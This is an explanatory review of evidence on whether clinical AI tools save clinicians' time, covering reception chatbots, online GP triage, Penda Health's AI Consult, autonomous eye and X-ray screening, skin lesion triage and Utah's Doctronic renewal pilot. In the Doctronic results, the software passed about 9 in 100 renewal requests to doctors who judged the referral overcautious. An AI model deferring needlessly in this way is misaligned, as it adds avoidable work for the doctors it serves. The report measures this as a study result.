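Chatbots can also direct patients to the right place before anyone takes their history. In 2024, *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* reported a randomised trial of SSPEC, a chatbot at a hospital reception desk. Patients spoke with the chatbot, and a nurse stepped in when its answer looked doubtful.

*From general to specific* describes software that used three checks to identify doubtful answers. It compared each answer with phrases typical of past errors, used a second language model to assess the risk, and checked the answer against the hospital's own information. Answers that failed these checks went to a nurse. The system missed six of the 40 answers that researchers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful.

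The trial analysed 2,164 patients. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review, reports that, with the chatbot rather than nurses alone, average satisfaction was 3.91 compared with 3.39, and patients had to repeat questions in 3.2% of conversations compared with 14.4%. The same nurses served many patients, and the analysis apparently did not account for this, so the results may be less certain than they look. Any time saved was the nurses', and a chatbot at reception saves doctors' time only if it stops patients from seeing the wrong specialist.

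### Online triage in general practice

In general practice, online triage could reduce doctors' work by sending some patients to a pharmacist or nurse, or by answering them without an appointment. Patients describe their problem in an online form or to a symptom checker, a program that asks about symptoms and advises how urgently to seek care. Staff or software then decide what happens next.

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a systematic review, finds that symptom checkers recognise more than 90% of urgent cases but often rate minor problems as urgent too. That is safer than missing emergencies, but it sends more people to a doctor.

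Triage by a doctor also takes time. *The Use of Triage in Primary Care in the UK*, a review, includes an English study of 3,680 calls from patients who wanted to see a doctor the same day. The doctor spoke to each patient first, for less than two minutes on average, and demand for face-to-face appointments fell by 39%. If an appointment takes ten minutes, 100 patients need 1,000 minutes without triage. With triage, the calls take 200 minutes and the remaining 61 appointments take 610, a saving of 19%. The saving would disappear if easier access led about 23% more patients to call and they needed appointments just as often.

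English data suggest that this risk is real. Practices have had to accept online requests throughout working hours since October 2025. NHS England (2026) counted 8.6 million requests in February 2026, 85% more than a year before, or 53% more after adjusting for the number of patients covered. Practices still received 31 million phone calls and had a record 39 million appointments in October 2025, though the appointments included tens of thousands of Covid vaccinations (NHS England, 2025).

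*Does online consultation end the 8am rush?*, an independent analysis of practice data from February 2026, compares practices with high and low online use. Those with high use received about ten fewer phone calls per 1,000 patients each weekday, but about 11 more online requests, so online contact seems to replace calls almost one for one. But a receptionist can often deal with a call, while two-thirds of the online requests in the busiest third of practices were clinical. If the same share of the extra requests were clinical and a doctor spent two minutes on each, they would take nearly two and a half hours a day in a practice with 10,000 patients. The practices may also differ in other ways, so online access may not explain the whole difference.

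Doctors have objected to the extra work. According to the BMA, the British doctors' union, 99% of the roughly 17,000 GPs who voted in March 2026 rejected changes to their contract, and the workload from online requests is one of the two issues it wants to negotiate first. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that the new contract does not let practices cap the number of online requests during core hours. Similarly, *Contacts with Patients in Croatian Family Medicine Practices* (Jug, 2026) found that daily contacts with patients rose 2.7-fold between 2019 and 2025. In 2025, 70.5% of contacts were virtual, but doctors also examined more patients in person than in 2019.

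These figures cover online contact in general, most of which needs no AI. Software that sorts the requests could reduce the work of reading them. *AI-powered triage boosts patient access* (Griffiths, 2024) describes an NHS-funded evaluation of a practice in New Malden, near London, where an AI system sorted requests without staff. Same-day appointments fell by 69%, and the wait for appointments booked in advance fell from 11 days to three. The practice also delivered 8% more consultations a day with the same staff, so doctors did not have fewer appointments. The evaluation covered one practice for about five months and compared it only with its own earlier results.

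Most other evidence is equally limited. The overview *AI Triage in Primary Care* describes most such systems as early, small or restricted to particular conditions. *AI triage in general practice*, a registered study led from the University of Manchester, will compare trends before and after the introduction of AI triage for online requests. It focuses mainly on whether urgent patients get care sooner, so it may not show whether practices need fewer appointments.

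## Advising the clinician during the visit

Some software gives advice during the visit, while the clinician is still deciding what to test for and prescribe, unlike a history chatbot, which finishes before the doctor sees the patient. Two large studies of such advice come from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Kenya has few doctors, so clinical officers, who are non-physician clinicians with a three-year diploma, provide most primary care. Any time the software frees at Penda is therefore clinical officers' time, not doctors'.

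### How AI Consult works

Penda's software, AI Consult, checks the electronic record while the clinical officer fills it in. The record has separate fields for the patient's complaint, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. Each time the officer fills in a field and moves on, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI LLM, along with a summary of Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action within about three seconds.

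| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A check mark |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell, which she can open or ignore |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A pop-up, which she must acknowledge before going on |

The officer makes every decision, and she can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit in which an officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. She received a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

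Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the advice right, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. In the first version, officers had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the officer had often told the patient what would happen next and found it awkward to take it back.

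The first version also gave some bad advice. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, asked physicians to review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the records, but the physicians judged it actively harmful in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 records, the officer's first notes contained a risk to the patient that the final notes removed. The officer changed nothing in 62% of all records. Penda's own quality team had earlier rated 99 responses and found none harmful. A rate of 7.8% would have produced about eight, so the two groups probably applied different standards.

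### Fewer errors in the notes

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda switched on the new version for about half of its clinical officers, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared visits to the 57 officers who had it with visits to the 49 who did not. They report 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups add up to 39,579.

Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, review the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know that the study involved AI. They scored the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the last seven weeks, after a month in which officers got used to the tool. Its error rates are calculated from the relative reductions that Korom and colleagues report and the number of visits it took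 to avert one error.

| Part of the visit | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

All four reductions are statistically significant, but a treatment error rate above 50% of patients is very high. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the high starting error rates and a non-standard measure of errors may have inflated the benefit.

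The physicians also often disagreed with each other. Two of them independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their treatment scores were within one point of each other only 67% of the time. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29 for the four parts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Random disagreement tends to make a difference between two groups look smaller, so it can't explain the benefit. A shared preference for fuller notes could explain some of it. By the end of the study, officers with the tool wrote a median of 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 without it, and a physician who sees only the notes can't tell an omitted question from an unrecorded one. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where this matters most.

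OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and employs several of the study's authors.

Patients reported little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That gap could be due to chance, and only about 38% of patients answered. Their answers may also be a poor measure of care, because patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged a visit partly by whether they got the medicines they expected.

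### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial that began four days after the 2025 study ended and followed up patients more thoroughly. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and 9,691 patients took part. Research assistants, who did not know which officers had the tool, phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days.

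The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) seen with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) seen without it, so the unadjusted odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. But in the trial's main result, which is adjusted, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval means the true effect could be a large benefit, no effect or slight harm.

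### How the raw and adjusted results can differ

The raw and adjusted figures can lead to opposite conclusions if the two groups of patients came from different clinics. Suppose the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both clinic A and clinic B, and clinic A has sicker patients. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
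| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

Results with the tool are better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of the patients seen with it came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An analysis that adjusts for clinic mainly compares patients within the same clinic, so it shows the benefit.

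The trial's patients were spread unevenly in this way. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. The 2025 study split the officers evenly within each clinic, but the trial apparently did not. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the uneven spread would produce it if failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman. The adjustment also allows for differences between individual officers.

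The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is imprecise. The adjusted results favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's result towards the average, so these are not 14 separate confirmations. News reports differ in which figure they use. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, while University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives failure rates of 2.2% against 2.0%. Both state that the difference was not statistically significant.

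The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

### Notes, alerts and prescriptions

The panel of family doctors also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better grade were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, for the treatment plan and for completeness.

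The doctors then reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The doctors thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284 cases. Since they approved of most of the advice, they probably wanted officers to follow more of it.

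Officers' prescriptions and diagnoses changed much less than their notes. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. They started treatment in 17% of those cases with the tool and 24% without it. None of these differences was statistically significant, and some of the groups were small.

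The model cost US$0.04 per patient, which would come to about $16,000 a year for all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, perhaps because officers chose cheaper ones, so the savings may have covered the model's cost. The researchers decided on this comparison after the trial, and the $0.04 leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software and training staff.

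### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 106 | 103 |
| Quality of care, judged from notes | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of a better grade 1.7 times as high |
| Patients' results, with and without the tool | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better | 2.2% and 2.0% treatment failure (adjusted odds ratio 0.77) |
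| Median length of visit, with and without the tool | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 and 11 minutes |

In both studies, reviewers preferred the notes written with the tool, but neither study showed a clear benefit to patients. The trial's researchers offer several explanations. Alastair Denniston, one of them, says in the University of Birmingham's announcement that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves, so a better decision changes little. Penda already audits its officers' work and gives them feedback, which leaves less to improve than in a weaker clinic. Two weeks may also be too short to see the benefit of treating conditions such as high blood pressure.

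Officers in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could learn from each other. Some of those working without the tool may also have learned from it in the earlier study, since many of the same people presumably took part in both. Officers who had the tool in early 2025 learned to make fewer of the mistakes that trigger a red alert. Over several weeks, the share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% for the other officers.

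The other possibility is that the notes improved more than the care did. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health extension worker, who has a three-year diploma, examined each patient and wrote a plan. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. Next, a doctor at the clinic examined and treated the same patient without using either plan, then rated both versions without being told which one the LLM had influenced.

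After seeing the LLM's advice, the health workers changed the medicines for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. In 95% of visits, they said the LLM helped them give better care. But doctors who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance. The advice did reduce the share of plans that lacked a needed medicine, by 2.5 points from 38%.

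Abaluck and colleagues also gave the notes of 59 patients to senior doctors at a university and its teaching hospital who had not met the patients. The researchers chose cases in which the clinic's doctors had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had seen a large change between the versions, so these cases aren't typical. The table shows how both groups of doctors judged the cases.

| Share of plans with an error | Original plan | Change with LLM advice |
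|---|---|---|
| Senior doctors, reading the notes | 63% | 16 points lower |
| Clinic doctors, who had examined the patients | 93% | 4 points lower (could be chance) |

Both Penda studies relied on doctors who read notes, so their gains in quality may be overstated in the same way. But the Nigerian result has another possible explanation. Much of the gap came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more care. The senior doctors may have understood the long-term risk better, or the clinic's doctors may have known which patients were unlikely to keep up the treatment.

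Laboratory results suggest that the advice changed which tests health workers ordered without helping them find more disease. After receiving the LLM's comments, they ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They missed about as many positive cases as before. They received 3.75 recommendations per patient and followed about a third, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

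The study could not measure whether advice saves doctors time, because a doctor saw every patient. Outside the study, the health workers would have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor, so fewer referrals could in principle save a lot of time.

Another study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, compared how well LLMs answer 5,609 clinical questions that Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected from 101 community health workers. It did not involve any visits.

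### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see too many warnings start to ignore even the important ones, a problem called alert fatigue. AI Consult ran about seven or eight checks per visit, and Penda spent much of its effort deciding which results should interrupt the officer.

In early tests, a red alert appeared whenever the history lacked some detail. Requiring full histories would have changed officers' work too much, so Penda loosened the rule, though missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. Another fault trapped officers in a loop, where closing a red alert triggered a new check of the half-written note and produced another red alert. Penda later added the green check mark after noticing that officers were waiting in case a warning was coming.

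Even after these changes, officers ignored many of the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last check was still red. In the first weeks it was 35% to 40%, both for officers who saw the alerts and for those without the tool, for whom the software ran the checks but hid the results. Penda then appointed peer coaches, discussed real cases in training sessions and showed each officer how she ranked against her colleagues. The share fell to 20% for officers with the tool and stayed at 40% for the rest.

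Errors followed the same pattern. Officers with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% fewer in the coached period. Much of the benefit therefore depended on work by Penda's managers and coaches, which the cost of $0.04 per patient doesn't include.

Reviewers found treatment errors more often when clinicians ignored a red alert. They found errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green, so a green check did not reliably mean the treatment was correct. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. This happened early in the rollout, when alerts did not always appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

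Clinicians can also use a tool less over time even when its advice is safe. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a pilot study in a large hospital's emergency department, reports that clinicians' use of the tool declined over four weeks. They may have had alert fatigue, or found the tool unhelpful or slow. Njeri told NPR that she finds AI Consult's recommendations helpful about half the time, and seldom wrong. Among the 15 randomised trials of prediction and decision support that Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed, results were mixed and depended on how well the tool fitted into clinicians' work.

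### Does advice save time?

In the 2025 study at Penda, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the AI tool and 13.0 without it, an increase of about a quarter. Penda has about 1,000 visits a day, so an extra 3.4 minutes on every visit would add up to about seven eight-hour shifts. Visits in which the tool ran few checks took about as long in both groups, and the gap widened as the number of checks rose. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers spent the extra time responding to alerts, and that better care may require longer visits. Some of the recorded increase may not be extra work, because Penda also coached officers with the tool to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards.

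In the randomised trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. A more detailed comparison found that visits with the tool were longer by at most a minute. The researchers gave officers no extra encouragement to follow the advice, which may explain why the tool took less of their time than in the earlier study.

Better decisions could also save time later if fewer patients have to come back. If the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, and each would have required another 11-minute visit, it saves about three seconds per patient. Some good advice adds work, as it did for the infant with the heart defect, who needed a specialist and may need surgery. AI Consult may therefore have improved officers' decisions, but it did not free a meaningful amount of their time.

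A tool with a narrower job can be faster. *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2025) tested advice on a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. In the online study, 102 Indonesian doctors each worked through nine written cases: three without help, three with an ordinary automatic risk calculator and three with an "AI" tool. The doctors did not know which tool was which.

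| | No help | Ordinary calculator | "AI" tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 72.8 seconds | 62.6 seconds | 63.6 seconds |
| Risk level correct | 44% | 46% | 71% |
| Correct statin prescription | 35% | 60% | 64% |

The "AI" was a mock-up. A general practitioner and three heart specialists wrote its advice and also decided the correct answers to the cases. The 71% therefore measures how often doctors accept correct advice, not how accurate a real program would be. In the other 29% of cases, they still chose the wrong risk level.

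The AI tool saved doctors about nine seconds per case, or 12%, and the ordinary calculator saved slightly more. Susanto and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter in practice. They estimate that an Indonesian primary care doctor sees 30 to 100 patients a day and that 12% of them need this assessment. Saving nine seconds on each would free up half a minute to two minutes a day. Both tools received the patient's data automatically, whereas many Indonesian clinics keep paper records. A doctor who had to type in the patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol would probably lose those nine seconds.

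## Diagnosis without a doctor

AI Consult left every decision to the clinical officer, so each visit still needed one. With autonomous reading, the software usually clears most of the people it tests without a clinician, and a doctor sees only those it flags.

### Who would have examined the people the tool clears?

Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 10% of them have, and the tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

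| | Has the disease | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to a doctor | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Cleared | 10 | 810 | 820 |

Half of the people referred are healthy, and ten of those cleared have the disease.

Whether this saves time depends on what would have happened without the tool. If a doctor would have examined all 1,000 people, the tool removes 820 examinations, or about 137 hours at ten minutes each. If nobody would have examined them, it adds 180 examinations, or 30 hours. The extra work may be worthwhile, since it uncovers 90 cases that nobody was looking for.

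Most services fall somewhere in between. The tool frees doctors' time only if the share of people who would have seen a doctor anyway is larger than the share it refers. If p is the share of people with the disease, then

share referred = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

which is 18% here. If half of the 1,000 people would have gone to a doctor anyway, the tool saves 320 examinations. If only 100 would have gone, it adds 80.

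### Eye screening for people with diabetes

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, affects about a third of people with diabetes and can blind them, but treatment works well if doctors find the disease early. American guidelines recommend an eye examination every year, but The Ophthalmologist reports that as few as 20% of patients have one.

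In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), the first autonomous diagnostic system in any medical specialty. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that in the 900-patient trial behind the authorisation, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, and the software could grade 96.1% of patients. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* points out that the system is autonomous only up to the referral, since the specialist still makes the final diagnosis.

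The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system. American insurers have had a billing code for such tests since 2021, but fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had one between 2019 and 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*.

The software often refers more than the 18% in the example. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports a trial in Rwanda in which 275 of 827 patients (33%) met the criteria for referral. If an American clinic referred a third of its patients and all of them went, eye specialists would see 333 per 1,000, up from 200 now. If half went, specialists would see 167, slightly fewer than now. In both cases, many more people would have had their eyes checked.

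England already screens people with diabetes for eye disease by photographing their retinas, and trained graders, most of whom are not doctors, read the pictures. EyeArt, an AI program that reads such photographs, detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in 30,405 English screening episodes. Using it there would mainly save graders' time.

### The trial in Bangladesh

The time saving is easiest to see in a clinic where specialists already examine every patient and cannot keep up. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues tested IDx-DR in such a clinic in Bangladesh, with three specialists (*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, 2023). Abramoff founded the company that makes the software.

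Researchers randomised 105 clinic days. Every day, software graded eye images from patients with diabetes who had no eye symptoms or known retinopathy. On 51 days, patients whom the software cleared went home with that result. On the other 54, all patients saw a specialist.

| | Days without AI results | Days with AI results |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with diabetes who saw a specialist | 920 | 858 |
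| Patients with diabetes whom the software cleared | 0 | 331 |
| Specialists' hours in clinic | 819 | 763 |
| Completed visits per specialist hour, diabetes | 1.14 | 1.59 |
| Completed visits per specialist hour, all patients | 3.36 | 4.05 |

Completed visits per specialist hour rose by 40% for patients with diabetes and by 21% for all patients. Dividing the visits by the hours gives a rate of about 1.12 patients with diabetes seen by specialists per hour on both kinds of day. The whole gain for this group came from the 331 patients who did not see a specialist. Their places went to other people in the queue.

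Abramoff and colleagues also report that productivity rose 2.65-fold after adjusting for patient complexity. They calculated this by multiplying visits per hour by an average complexity score, which was 2.80 for patients who still needed a specialist after the software's result and 1.06 for the comparison group. The specialists saw harder cases because the software had screened out the easy ones, so the figure does not mean they worked 2.65 times as fast.

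Measured against human graders, the software had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 84.0%. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that about six of the 331 patients sent home had disease that needed a referral, and that about 40% of the patients it flagged did not need one. The clinic scheduled about as many treatments for diabetic eye disease per day with the software (0.61) as without it (0.70), so the extra visits did not lead to more treatment during the trial.

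Clinics with booked appointments may gain less because, as Abramoff and colleagues explain, specialists there see more patients only if staff schedule more appointments. The trial also covered only one disease in one health system.

### Do referred patients go to the specialist?

A referral helps the patient, and takes up a specialist's time, only if the patient attends. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening as after the usual process (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty as low. The studies differed greatly, and some clinics also phoned patients or sent them reminders.

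Part of the benefit comes from speed. In the Rwandan trial, the software selected the patients for referral in both groups. One group got the result immediately, and the other got it three to five days later, after a human had graded the pictures. Among the patients referred, 51.5% of the first group saw an eye specialist, compared with 39.6% of the second. That is about 40 more visits for every 1,000 people screened.

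An American trial with young people shows how a tool can improve care without adding to specialists' work. Doctors referred all 83 patients in the control group for an eye examination, and 18 went. In the other group, which was about the same size, the software tested everyone and referred 25, of whom 16 went. Eye specialists therefore saw almost as many patients from the software group as from the control group, but all of those from the software group had tested positive.

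A larger, non-randomised study at Johns Hopkins had a similar result. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026) covers 3,745 adults whom primary care clinics referred to the university's eye institute, and finds that more at-risk patients attended after the clinics introduced AI screening.

In some places, few referred patients reach a specialist. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, only nine of 64 referred patients (14%) went for a review, and some of those went to facilities without eye care. Patients most often missed the review because of the harvest. With so few attending, AI screening added little work for specialists and did little for patients.

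Unreadable images can add more work than false alarms. In the trial behind the FDA's authorisation, the software could not grade about 4% of patients. In three of the studies that Leigh and colleagues reviewed, the share of ungradable images was 29%, 35% and 58%. The highest figure comes from Thailand, where staff did not use drops to widen patients' pupils for the first three months. If the software in the earlier example couldn't grade 30% of the 1,000 people and the clinic referred all of them, specialists would receive 300 ungraded patients plus 126 flagged ones, or 426 people instead of 180.

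The software may still be the cheaper option. AJMC (2026) describes a Canadian comparison in which only a small proportion of patients needed an extra visit to a specialist. Patients and the people who accompanied them bore most of the screening costs.

### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Many clinics have never had anyone to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis screening, but software can do it. Since 2021, WHO has recommended that programmes may use computer-aided detection instead of a human reader for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. The software gives each X-ray a score but does not diagnose tuberculosis, so people who score above a threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test.

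Qin and colleagues (2021) compared five such programs on the X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka, about 15% of whom had tuberculosis. All five did better than the Bangladeshi radiologists who read the same X-rays, and each could have halved the number of sputum tests while finding more than 90% of cases. One of the programs was qXR, the program from the LungIMPACT trial.

WHO's minimum standard for a test of this kind is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The table applies this standard to 1,000 people in a clinic like those in Dhaka and 1,000 people in a village where 0.5% have the disease.

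| | Clinic, 15% with tuberculosis | Village, 0.5% with tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Sputum tests after the software | 390 | about 300 |
| Cases found | 135 | 4 or 5 |
| Sputum tests per case found | 3 | about 67 |

The software spares 610 people a laboratory test in the clinic but adds about 300 tests in the village, where nobody was screening before. Neither use frees much of a doctor's time unless a doctor used to read the X-rays.

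### Skin lesions in the NHS

In England, GPs send patients with suspicious moles and other skin lesions to dermatologists on an urgent cancer pathway, and most of the lesions turn out to be harmless. DERM, a program from the British company Skin Analytics, analyses a magnified photograph of the lesion and classifies it as a type of cancer, a precancerous condition or benign. Hospitals can use it to discharge patients whose lesions it classifies as benign without review by a dermatologist, who would otherwise assess them all.

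In 2025, NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. Early results suggested that DERM could roughly halve the number of urgent referrals that reach a dermatologist. NICE also wanted better evidence on people with black or brown skin.

The time this saves depends on how dermatologists worked before. Suppose the software clears 50 of 100 patients. If a dermatologist would have seen each of those 50 in person for 15 minutes, it saves 12.5 hours. But many hospitals already have dermatologists review photographs, and at three minutes each the saving falls to 2.5 hours. In both cases, someone still has to take the photographs.

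### Normal chest X-rays

A program that reports normal chest X-rays by itself would also remove work that radiologists do now. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval for this in 2022. It reports only the X-rays it classes as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to the radiologist.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial program of this kind on the X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), whereas the radiologists' original reports identified about 72% of them. Missing so few abnormal X-rays meant flagging many normal ones too, and the program cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays. These made up 7.8% of all the X-rays, far below the 40% that Langlotz assumed in his projection of radiologists' workload.

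Normal X-rays are also the quickest to read. In the study of 18,680 chest X-rays described earlier, radiologists took about 13 seconds on each one the software marked as normal. At that speed, clearing 78 of every 1,000 X-rays saves 17 minutes out of about four hours of reading. The software could clear a larger share for patients referred by GPs, who are healthier than hospital patients.

LungIMPACT gives an idea of what might be missed if nobody read the X-rays that the software found normal. For 22 of its patients with lung cancer, only the human reporter had called the X-ray abnormal. A hospital that wanted to leave X-rays unread would use a more cautious software setting, which would miss fewer cancers but also clear fewer X-rays.

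### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether software can make a treatment decision. In January 2026, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waived some of its rules so that the company Doctronic could automate prescription renewals. Renewing a prescription requires checking that the medicine still works and is still safe, though it isn't a diagnosis. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

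The software confirms which medicine the patient takes, then checks for new side effects, drug interactions and allergies, and whether the treatment still works. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the software may renew 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, though the state has since removed one. The software may not renew controlled substances, change a dose or start a new medicine.

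The pilot has three phases, which Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out:

1. A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The software issues renewals, and a doctor reviews them soon afterwards.
3. Doctors check a random sample.

Healthesystems reports that phase one of Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah covers the first 250 patients and phase two the next 1,000, with every decision reviewed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that 10% of cases are checked in phase two. The difference matters for workload because reviewing every renewal afterward takes about as long as reviewing it beforehand.

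Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, so it had not yet saved doctors any reviews. The state has published results for the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. Per 100 requests, they come to:

| The software | The reviewing doctor | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
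| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information first | 6 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Found this overcautious | 9 |

If the software worked alone at this level, doctors would handle 28 of every 100 requests, or 19 if Doctronic could remove all the overcautious referrals. But about six patients in 100 would get a renewal that a doctor would have held back, for example to wait for a laboratory result.

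A second Doctronic doctor reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises agreement with the software from 91% to 97%. This method favours the software, because the renewals the first doctor approved were not reviewed again, and a second doctor might have rejected some of them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. The sample is small and the reviewers work for the company, but the state has begun an independent evaluation.

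After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers found ways a user might deliberately trick the system. The office says it has no robust evidence of benefits yet because the company will measure most of them in later phases.

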